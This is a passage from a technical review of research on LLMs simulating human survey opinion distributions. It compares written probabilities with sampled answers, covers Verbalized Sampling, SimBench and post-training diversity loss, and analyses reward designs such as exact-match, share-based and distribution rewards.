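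Those improvements are large, but they apply to the totals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also scored the written probabilities against each respondent's own answer. Sonnet's Brier loss on the World Values Survey was 0.81, worse than the 0.74 for a simple prediction based on how people with similar demographics had answered. The model also greatly overstated how much people's demographics determine their views, and asking for probabilities barely reduced this. A model can therefore write a good distribution for the whole population while stereotyping the groups within it. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, 85% of the written distributions for the World Values Survey were unusable.

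*BehaviorBench* tested newer models on a personality questionnaire, giving them each respondent's demographics. The figures below are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better. Resampling the human answers gives 0.26, which is about as low as a model could get.

| Model | Sampled answers | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 |
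| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Centaur is the exception because its developers trained it on records of how people behaved in psychology experiments. It samples people's answers better than general-purpose models do but is much worse at describing their distribution. The advantage of written percentages therefore comes from how developers currently train general-purpose models, and different training can reverse it.

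The amount of information about each person also matters. When the prompt for a sampled answer included the person's replies to the rest of the questionnaire, Opus 5's distance fell to 0.34, slightly better than the 0.39 for its written percentages. People who fit such a detailed prompt probably disagree much less.

### Drawing the answers outside the model

Some users need individual answers, for example to populate a simulated town. Meister and colleagues suggest that these users ask the model for percentages and use a separate program to sample from them. For the group of 100, the program would generate a random number between 0 and 1, then return A if it is below 0.6, B if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and C otherwise. If the written percentages don't add up to 100, the program should rescale them first.

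This solves the sampling problem completely. The draws are independent, they follow the stated shares, and one request to the model is enough for any number of them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) shows how much effort that can save. When it asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose a travel destination 300 times, the model named only two places. A single written distribution contained 35. (This comparison shows that the written list is more varied, but not that real travellers would choose those places in those proportions.)

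However, drawing answers with a random number generator doesn't correct errors in the model's percentages. If 98% of a group agree and the model states a 90/10 split, the simulated group will have five times as many dissenters as the real one. GPT-4o-mini did overstate disagreement in nearly unanimous groups. For such groups, giving the most common answer every time may be more accurate.

Drawing each answer separately also loses the links between one person's answers. To keep them, the program could draw the first answer, add it to the prompt, and get new percentages from the model for the second question. This takes much more computation, because the model has to generate new percentages for every question and nearly every simulated person.

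### Verbalized Sampling

The external draw needs a list of options, which a joke or a conversation doesn't have. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the model write the options too. Its standard prompt asks for five possible responses, each with a probability.

To explain why this helps, Zhang and colleagues argue first that the people who rate responses for preference training favour familiar-sounding text, even when it is no better. They checked this on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and the raters tended to find the more predictable response more helpful.

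Suppose this bias adds α ln s(k) to the reward, where s(k) is the starting model's probability for response k and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β shows that, among equally good responses, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

s(k) raised to the power 1 + α/β

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, which is the same as a temperature of 0.5. The most typical response becomes more likely even though raters don't think it is any better.

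Zhang and colleagues then point out that the most typical response depends on the request. For a joke about coffee, it's one particular joke, but for several jokes with probabilities, it's a varied list, which may resemble the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining.

On creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu 3 70B, through its training and measured how much its poems differed in meaning. The diversity score was 45% before post-training. After preference training, it was 11% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. Much of the variety was evidently still in the model, but an ordinary prompt no longer produced it.

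It's less clear that the probabilities make the difference. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, an ordinary prompt scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and Verbalized Sampling scored 3.01, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. But for stories, the plain list hardly helped, raising the score from 2.74 to 2.76, while Verbalized Sampling reached 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) concludes that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 90% with the plain request and 84% with probabilities.

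A varied list of answers can represent a population only if the software uses the model's written probabilities as weights when it picks one. If it picks evenly among A, B and C instead, the group of 100 appears to split into thirds. One version of the prompt asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, which may help find unusual stories but would rule out both A and B.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that a model's stated probabilities can track a real distribution. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities, the average over ten attempts closely followed how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. An ordinary prompt kept returning states like California and Texas. But this test used the frequency of names in text, so it doesn't show that stated probabilities would match the spread of opinions in a population.

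The Verbalized Sampling paper's closest test to simulating a population used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. The model played the person being persuaded. In one setup, it wrote five candidate replies at each turn and gave each a probability, and software drew one according to those probabilities. Verbalized Sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the human one than ordinary prompting did. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on real conversations like these, although its replies were still more complex than people's.

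### Remembered polls and free text

Most of these tests use published surveys, so a model may be reproducing memorised results. The 2022 survey that Gong, Sanders and Schneier used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023. They think it unlikely that the data included results for their specific groups, but they can't rule it out. Memorisation could also bias the comparison in favour of stating a distribution, because news reports and polling websites print percentages, and a model that had memorised them would state them more easily than it would reproduce them by sampling one answer at a time.

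Tests on unpublished data would settle whether memorisation explains the advantage of written percentages. *Beyond Averages* uses a private experiment from 2010 on how Korean shoppers bought instant noodles, but it only samples answers and doesn't ask for percentages. Meister and colleagues used book ratings that were new when they ran their tests, so the model couldn't have memorised them. Averaged over the book ratings and OpinionQA, GPT-4's written percentages scored 0.204, where lower is better, compared with 0.237 for its strings of sampled answers and 0.250 for people's guesses. That average doesn't show whether the advantage holds for the books alone.

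These results also may not carry over to free text. Meister and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions can oversimplify people's views, and that other researchers have found that models express different opinions when they answer in their own words. A model that correctly writes "10% C" might still argue for C badly, or never mention it when asked an open question. To test this, researchers would have to collect open-ended answers from people and from the model, sort both into the same categories, and compare the shares. The sorting would introduce errors, and some answers, such as "C, but only for new buildings", might not fit any category.

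## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

The tests so far varied the prompt but not the model. Researchers can also put the same question to a model from before and after post-training, since some developers release the base model, which has only been through pretraining, alongside the finished assistant. If post-training pushes models towards the majority answer, the finished assistant should lose the most accuracy on questions where people disagree the most.

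### SimBench

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets in which people from more than 130 countries answered survey questions, rated jokes, chose between lotteries and settled moral dilemmas. It tested how well 45 models, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, predicted various groups' answers.

The SimBench score is based on total variation distance. A model scores 100 if the share of its answers going to each option matches people's exactly, and 0 if its shares are only as close to people's as an even split across the options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. A score of 100 isn't realistic, because some of the human data is noisy. The lottery questions, for example, average only 17 answers each.

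Hu and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of 13 models, using "instruction tuning" loosely to mean post-training in general. They grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, using the same 0-to-1 measure of spread as Liu and colleagues, and calculated how much the score rose or fell after post-training.

On questions where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased, with a correlation of −0.94, and reached zero at a spread of about 0.8. On the most divided questions, the base models were more accurate. The 60/30/10 group has a spread of 0.82, which is almost exactly where post-training stops helping.

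The correlation looks so strong partly because Hu and colleagues plotted averages over many questions, and individual questions vary much more. In a separate analysis of single answers, the dataset, the model and the amount of human disagreement together explained only 17% of the variation in error.

### How each version gave its answer

Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from the token probabilities of the answer letters, but they asked the tuned models to write percentages. Each comparison therefore changes both the training and the answer format.

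When Hu and colleagues also used token probabilities to read tuned models' answers, every model they tested did much worse than when it gave percentages, and many scored far below zero. The average benefit of post-training on SimBench therefore depends on asking for percentages. Someone who plans to use token probabilities might be better off with the base model.

This difference in format can't easily explain why tuned models did worse on the most divided questions, since they were tested in the format that suits them. But the base models may have had an advantage on those questions that didn't depend on any information about people's opinions. An even split across three options is 0.62 away from a population that divides 95/4/1, 0.27 away from 60/30/10 and only 0.02 away from 35/33/32. A base model with nearly equal token probabilities for every option would therefore appear more accurate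 as people disagreed more, even without such information. Some of the base models, such as Llama 3.1 70B with a score of 1.21, were barely better than an even split overall.

Asking the base models for percentages as well would help to separate these explanations, but SimBench reports no such test. Although base models often struggle to follow instructions, a few worked examples in the prompt might be enough to get percentages from them.

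The same problem affects Hu and colleagues' attempt to explain the trade-off. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of post-training into a part that works through an intermediate step, here the spread of the model's answers, and a part that doesn't. Post-training reduced the spread by 0.11, and each unit of spread added 15.60 points, so the narrower spread lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points (the small discrepancy comes from rounding). Everything else about post-training added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

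Hu and colleagues suggest that the 6.46-point gain comes from following instructions better, but "everything else" also includes the switch to written percentages, and the analysis can't separate the effect of that switch. The estimated loss of 1.74 points also applies only to written percentages. Liu and colleagues found that token probabilities give much narrower distributions than written percentages, so comparing both versions by token probabilities would probably show a larger loss of spread. The analysis also assumes that extra spread has the same effect on every question, although it must hurt when people nearly all agree.

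The type of post-training also matters. Centaur, which is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on records of psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model and 16.56 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Meta's version did best on questions where people agreed, while Centaur, like a base model, did better the more people disagreed. At the 8B size, a smaller version of Centaur scored highest at 14.50, followed by the base model at 4.12 and the instruction-tuned version at −0.15.

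### Reasoning models and disputed labels

The exact-match rewards used in RLVR should favour the majority answer even when the model has good data. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in released models in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared RLHF models with reasoning models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR, and four smaller models derived from it.

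The models had to predict what share of human raters had given each item a certain label. There were five sets of labels. One recorded whether social media posts were hate speech, one recorded which of two chatbot responses was more helpful, and three recorded whether posts expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. Ni and colleagues tested 60 setups, made up of every combination of:

- an RLHF model that answered immediately, an RLHF model that reasoned step by step, or an R1 model
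- five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters
- a prompt with or without five worked examples
- written percentages or ten sampled answers

The comparison used 1,000 random items and 200 disputed ones from each dataset. An item counted as disputed if at least two raters, making up between a third and a half of the total, disagreed with the majority. The table shows how often the first method in each row beat the second. The last two rows use written percentages.

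| Comparison | Closer to raters' shares, random items | Closer to raters' shares, disputed items | Better at predicting the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentages vs sampled answers | 92.5% | 98.3% | 28.3% |
| R1 models vs RLHF models | 62% | 18% | 36% |
| RLHF models with step-by-step reasoning vs without | 72% | 70% | 66% |

The R1 models won only 18% of the comparisons on disputed items, although they won most of those on random items. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to cause the poor results on disputed items, because RLHF models improved when they reasoned step by step. Having the R1 models think for longer rarely made a significant difference.

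The average errors are less lopsided than the win rates. On disputed items, averaged over all the datasets and sizes, the distances from the raters' shares were:

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, immediate answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| R1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without examples, the R1 models were slightly more accurate than RLHF models that answered immediately. With examples, the R1 models were the least accurate, though step-by-step reasoning no longer helped the RLHF models much either.

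None of these averages is good. The minority's share was always at least a third, so a model that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.17. However, the models were not told that Ni and colleagues had picked these items for being disputed.

Picking items this way also distorts the test. If 80% of all possible raters would call a post hateful, five raters would still split 3–2 in that direction about 20% of the time, and the post would then count as disputed. A model that correctly wrote "80%" would be marked 20 points too high. The test therefore favours models that write middling percentages, and it may exaggerate how badly the R1 models predict disagreement. The random items don't have this problem.

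Ni and colleagues drew ten answers from each model, but their prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that gave the majority label all ten times was following the prompt, so it's unsurprising that sampling was better at finding the majority label and worse at showing disagreement. Tests that ask the model to answer as an individual member of a group, such as those by Gong, Sanders and Schneier, are better evidence about sampling.

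The R1 models' results also can't be attributed to the RLVR reward alone. Only the largest model was trained with RLVR. DeepSeek made the other four by supervised fine-tuning of existing models on text written by R1, so they were trained to imitate its outputs but not with an exact-match reward. The RLHF models differ from the R1 models in their training examples, developers and length of reasoning, as well as in the reward.

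Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with DeepSeek-V3, its RLHF counterpart. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's output discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. R1's focus on the guidelines could come from training on mathematics and code, where the instructions usually settle the answer.

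On SimBench, which covers both divided and undivided questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.52 and a later version of V3 scored 32.89. This fits Ni and colleagues' results for random items, where R1 models did slightly better. Extra reasoning made little difference on SimBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned first, and o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer.

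### Variety inside one answer

A model that gives everyone the same answer may still include several views if the answer is long enough. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that much of the variety that seems to disappear in post-training is still present within single, longer answers.

They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, partly on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question five times. The chat model's answers were much more alike. On average, two of its answers to the same question shared 36% of their distinct words, compared with 17% for the base model. But its answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words to the base model's 37. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model gave many more that presented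 both.

Lake and colleagues also found that when a base model's answer contained a lot of information that the chat model left out, GPT-4 usually rated the answer unhelpful. They conclude that post-training mostly removes irrelevant text and gathers the useful points into one response. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model becomes less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton pluralistic.

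This is a good reason not to treat every drop in variety between answers as erasing minority views. If the group of 100 were answering an essay question, a single reply that explained A, B and C would leave nobody out. But that reply wouldn't show how many people hold each view, and a model limited to one letter couldn't explain all three.

The evidence that post-training removes little of value is weaker. GPT-4 has also been through post-training, and it might rate an unusual opinion as unhelpful for the same reason that the chat model omits it. Lake and colleagues also didn't compare the answers with the views of any population, so they couldn't check whether rare opinions remained.

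### Which stage reduces variety

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training is responsible. They first suspected RLHF after a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated responses rather than using RLHF.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, repeated the test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not show the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model's token probabilities were not consistently more varied than those of the two trained models.

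The post used only four prompts, and a later update acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed RLHF making the model's probabilities more extreme. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was obviously repetitive when it wrote poems, and that token probabilities could miss this. A model may have many options for the next word and still end every story the same way. The part of the post's argument that remains is that RLHF has no special role, since supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers.

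Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that earlier papers attributed the loss of diversity to different stages: DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. They suspected that the training data might matter as much as the method, and tested this on Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage.

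Olmo 3 comes in several versions that share a base model. The Think version was trained on reasoning text generated by two other models, and the Instruct version on a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

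| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, while in DPO Instruct lost much more than Think did. The two versions ended with nearly the same amount of variety. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Instruct had already lost variety before its own fine-tuning, and it regained some when it trained on broader data.

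These results suggest another explanation for Ni and colleagues' findings. The four smaller R1 models were trained on reasoning text from one teacher model, much as Think was trained on text from two. Imitating a narrow set of examples could have made the models' predictions less sensitive to disagreement, whatever reward was used to train the teacher.

The RL-Zero models changed little in training, so their 93% is only weak evidence against the theory that reward training erases less common answers, even though they were trained with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Variety fell where verifiable rewards had a strong effect. On the same problems, the reinforcement learning stage reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

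Some of the variety that models lose in post-training consists of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct answers. The remaining share was less than 10% on one set of programming problems, around 60% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. They conclude that Lake and colleagues' explanation is right for some tasks and not for others. This check is hard to apply to opinions, because a minority view isn't an error.

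The drop was especially steep on PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial topics, where Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. Turning off Think's reasoning didn't restore it. Think's answers to these prompts still often contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or just inconsistency. A model could score well on their measures by arguing for the same position in 16 very different ways, and they point out that the measures can't show which perspectives have disappeared.

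SimBench does compare models with human shares, and it includes the stages of an earlier family, OLMo 2:

| Size | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score at every size, but Hu and colleagues also switched from token probabilities to written percentages at that stage. The later columns all use percentages, so they are easier to compare. DPO lowered the score of the smallest model by 8 points and raised the scores of the other two by 30 and 9. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed each score by less than 2 points. These results don't identify any single stage as a consistent cause of lower scores, and a stage that makes a model's text less varied may still help it to describe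 a population.

### Models from 2026

Most of this evidence comes from superseded models. Lake and colleagues' main results come from Llama 2, released in 2023, and the forum post is about versions of GPT-3. Ni and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and related models from early 2025. SimBench's newest models also date from the first half of 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Olmo 3 is more recent, but the versions that Karouzos and colleagues studied are small.

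Companies don't release the base versions of the leading commercial models, so outsiders can only test these models after post-training. *BehaviorBench* tested them on nine tasks, including economic games and personality questionnaires, and compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. The last column gives the error in the average answer, in units of the human standard deviation.

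| Model | Ratio of standard deviations | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the error in the average fell by more than a third, but the spread didn't improve. GPT 5.6 Sol had almost the same spread as GPT 4.1, which came out in 2025. The narrowness therefore persists in much newer models, even where estimates of the average have improved. *BehaviorBench* can't show that post-training causes it, though Centaur's result shows that a different kind of training can largely avoid it.

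Trying to guess each person's answer correctly would also tend to produce a ratio below 1. Most of the tasks described a person and asked what they would do, and a model that always gives its best guess leaves out the disagreement among people with similar descriptions. The rankings fit this explanation. Out of 20 models, Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals and ninth at matching distributions, while Centaur came 18th and second, respectively.

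*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also found little progress between generations. Versions of GPT-5 averaged 59.9 on a 100-point scale for how well the simulated answers resembled people's, while versions of GPT-4.1 averaged 57.0. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's scores.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the benefit of using a more capable model depended on the answer format. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models, was the furthest from the human distribution on both surveys when the models wrote out probabilities, but the closest on both when they gave single answers. With single answers on the survey of US attitudes, its Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.082 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it was also the worst of the four at predicting individual answers on that survey, so the closer match doesn't show that it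 represented people better. Random mistakes can look like human variety when the answers are added up.

The larger models' single answers followed stereotypes more closely. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. At that level, few simulated people disagree with others who share their politics.

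## Experiments that reward matching individual answers

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of one reward. A cleaner test is to train copies of one model on the same survey answers with different rewards. Ziaei did this with World Values Survey data from 12 countries, using 50,000 respondent-question pairs for training and 10,000 for testing.

For each pair, the model read a description of about 60 words covering the respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad values, then answered with one number on the question's scale. Training used 15 questions and the test used six others, so a model could improve on the test only by applying what it had learned to new questions.

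Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each prompt several times, eight in this case. Answers that earn more than the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Ziaei tried two rewards:

- The exact-match reward paid 1 for the respondent's own answer. A wrong answer lost up to 1 point, depending on how far off it was.
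- The share reward paid each answer in proportion to how many people in the respondent's country gave it, with the most common answer earning 1. In a country that split 60/30/10, A would earn 1, B 0.5 and C 0.17.

The spread ratio in the table is the ratio of standard deviations, averaged over countries and questions.

| Qwen 3.5 9B | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
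| Before survey training | 38.4% | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| Exact-match reward | 38.6% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Share reward | 47.5% | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The share reward pushed Qwen towards the most common answer, as a linear reward should. Qwen's answers also moved closer to people's overall, because it had often been wrong about which answer was common. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, 79% of respondents chose "never", but only 19% of Qwen's original answers were correct.

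However, these results don't show how the model's probabilities changed. Ziaei ran the main tests at temperature 0, so the model gave one fixed answer for each description and question, and all the spread in the table comes from differences between simulated people. The share reward is the same for everyone in a country, so it encourages the model to ignore the rest of the description. A model that did so completely would have a spread ratio of zero. An exact-match reward doesn't encourage this, because a model can match more people by answering differently for different descriptions. The fall to 0.21 therefore reflects both the reward's linearity and its failure to account for individual differences.

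### Why the exact-match reward did so little

The exact-match reward changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.5). Ziaei suggests that the reward gave training no stable direction because people with identical descriptions often disagree. But noise from this disagreement should average out over 50,000 examples, and the model should still slowly become more likely to give the majority answer.

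GRPO's arithmetic may explain why it gained so much faster under the share reward. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If people split 60/40 between yes and no, and the model can't predict who said which, it might give four yeses and four noes in a group of eight answers. Under the share reward, "yes" then scores +1 after the adjustment and "no" scores −1, whoever the respondent is. Under exact match, "yes" scores +1 for the 60% who said yes and −1 for the other 40%, which averages +0.2. The average push towards the majority is therefore five times as strong under the share reward.

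The runs also used different batch sizes, 16 for exact match and 128 for the share reward. Smaller batches make each update noisier but allow more updates from the same data. Because Ziaei tested only on new questions, the exact-match model may also have learned something about the 15 training questions that it couldn't apply elsewhere. The result is good evidence that this run didn't change the model much, but weak evidence that exact match is harmless.

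### Tulu 3 and the loss of spread in Nigeria

Ziaei also tested Tulu 3 70B at each stage of its post-training, and after further training on the survey.

| Version | Accuracy | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
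| After RLVR | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version, trained on the survey | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Spread fell most during supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward for correct answers. RLVR made little further difference, but it rewarded performance on tasks such as mathematics, so this result is weak evidence of what an exact-match reward on survey answers would do. The base model's spread was wider than people's, but it also received a plainer prompt because it has no chat format.

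For the survey training, Ziaei used DPO, pairing each respondent's answer with a different answer that someone else had given to the same question and training the model to prefer the respondent's. This method should strongly favour the majority. In the group of 100, 60 people chose A and 30 of the other 40 chose B, so A is preferred to B in 45% of pairs. B is preferred to A in about 26%, which makes the first result 1.75 times as common as the second. Ziaei set β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, to 0.05. If the model can't distinguish between respondents, the ideal solution multiplies the starting odds of A against B by 1.75²⁰, or about 73,000.

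A temperature test suggests that the trained Tulu model became nearly certain of its answers. At temperature 1, only 3.7% of its answers differed from those at temperature 0, so its top answer must have had an average probability of about 96%. People who share a description disagree far more than the model's answers vary, since the descriptions explain only about a tenth of the variation in people's real answers. Sampling at temperature 1 raised the spread ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51, and from 0.62 to 0.65 for a version of Qwen trained with the same method. Ziaei didn't run this test on the models trained with the exact-match and share rewards.

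The survey-trained Tulu kept 87% of the human spread in Great Britain but only 11% in Nigeria. Yet its accuracy was higher in Nigeria (61%) than in Great Britain (54%). On the question about beating one's wife, the model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents. This matched 79% of their answers, but the average answer in Kenya was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

A model that gives one answer per description will inevitably lose some spread. Ziaei calculates that a model that always gave the average answer of people with the same description would have a spread ratio of about 0.31, both overall and in Nigeria. Tulu's ratio for Nigeria was lower, so Ziaei concludes that the model discarded variation that the descriptions could have explained. But this doesn't follow for a model that gives the most common answer. If people with one description split 90/10 between "1" and "2", and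 people with another split 60/40, the two groups have different averages but the same most common answer. Tulu's result in Nigeria might be partly because many groups of Nigerians with different descriptions share a most common answer. Either way, the loss is equally serious for a user who wants to represent Nigerian opinion.

### When one answer is easier to match

*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on real online shopping sessions to predict a customer's next action, which could be clicking on something, typing a search or ending the session. The model had to name the right button out of possibly thousands to match a click exactly, but only had to write "terminate" to match the end of a session.

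Their full method gave partial credit for the right kind of action and extra credit for difficult details. Replacing this with a reward of 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise barely changed exact accuracy, which went from 27.7% to 27.0%. But the F1 score for the kind of action, which falls if a model neglects some kinds, dropped from 31% to 12% as the model increasingly chose to end the session.

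The scores for each kind of action imply that about 27% of the test actions were "terminate", so a model that always ended the session would have been about as accurate as the full method. Clicks and searches were each a little more common, but they were divided among a huge number of different buttons and search terms, so "terminate" was the most common exact answer. An exact-match reward on written opinions might have a similar effect, because a short stock answer such as "I don't know" is easier to match than any particular argument.

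A simpler setup that added only an exact-match reward after supervised training didn't cause this collapse. Accuracy barely changed, from 16.8% to 16.6%, much like Ziaei's null result. *Customer-R1* (2025) gave its shopping model information about each customer. It reports better predictions of rare actions but still a bias towards frequent, simple ones.

### A reward that takes the model's own shares into account

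Ma and colleagues tried to fix the exact-match reward by adding a second reward for matching the population. Their method, distributionally-verifiable rewards, resembles the one in *Sample What You Say*, which rewards each answer with its target share minus the share the model already gives it. But Ma and colleagues describe a different person in nearly every prompt, so they have to combine the model's answers across prompts to measure how it represents a group.

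They trained Qwen3-4B on OpinionQA. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model reads a respondent's profile, which lists up to 12 attributes such as age, party and religion. It reasons about the question and gives eight answers.
2. The software adds these answers to a running record of how the model answers that question for each group the respondent belongs to, such as women or Republicans.
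3. It picks one of those groups at random and pays each answer the human share in that group minus the model's running share.
4. It adds 1 if the answer matches the respondent's own, and 0.1 if the reply has the right format.
5. GRPO compares the eight totals and updates the model.

If 60% of Republicans chose A but the model has been giving A for 90% of them, the distribution reward for A is −0.30. If 30% chose B and the model gives B for only 8%, the reward for B is +0.22. For ordered answers, Ma and colleagues use cumulative shares instead, so the reward also reflects how far apart the options are.

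Each new set of eight answers counts for a fifth of the running record, to keep the record fairly stable. At any time, the record effectively reflects only about nine sets, nearly all from different respondents, so it is a noisy measure of how the model represents a group.

The table compares four versions of the model. In each cell, the first figure is for the training questions with new respondents, and the second is for questions from another survey wave. Divergence is Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower is better), and group correlation is distinctive profile correlation (higher is better).

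| Training | Accuracy | Divergence | Group correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% / 51.5% | 0.169 / 0.120 | 0.218 / 0.231 |
| Exact-match reward | 51.6% / 53.5% | 0.104 / 0.103 | 0.301 / 0.310 |
| Supervised fitting to group shares | 47.2% / 45.9% | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.077 / 0.062 |
| Exact match plus distribution reward | 52.4% / 53.1% | 0.068 / 0.088 | 0.329 / 0.328 |

Adding the distribution reward to exact match cut divergence by 34.5% on the training questions and 14.6% on the new ones. Divergence fell in all three training runs and for every demographic group tested. Supervised fitting had much lower divergence, but its low group correlation shows that it lost most of the differences between groups.

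Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about whether easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Among real respondents, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said it contributes "a great deal". The exact-match model gave that answer for 46% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans, reversing the party difference. The model trained with the distribution reward gave it for 51% and 25%. They selected this one question, the test included only 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans, and the average improvement over all questions was much smaller.

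### Why exact match improved the distribution

Training on exact match reduced divergence from 0.169 to 0.104, but some or all of that improvement may have come before the exact-match reward was applied, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the reward favouring the majority answer. Both models trained by reinforcement learning started from a version of Qwen that had already had supervised training on its own successful predictions. To create those training examples, Ma and colleagues had the untrained model make four attempts at predicting each of 60,000 survey answers and kept the first attempt that matched, which left 33,045 examples. They didn't report how well the model did after this supervised training, so comparing the final model with the untrained one doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

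Selecting matches can improve a badly mistaken model. For example, a model that gives 10/30/60 for the group of 100 usually picks the least popular answer. With four attempts per person, the matches would split about 39/43/18. If the model learned those shares, its total variation distance from the truth would fall from 0.50 to 0.21. But if the model was already right at 60/30/10, the same procedure would give 69/27/4 and move C closer to disappearing.

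The exact-match reward could have helped for the same reason. If people split 60/30/10 across answers A, B and C, even a model that always answers A is closer to that split than one that answers 10/30/60. The untrained model had many mistakes to correct on the training questions, where it was right for only 39.9% of people. Drawing answers at random from each question's overall shares would have been right for 46.4%. On the new questions, where the model's accuracy started at 51.5%, divergence fell only from 0.120 to 0.103.

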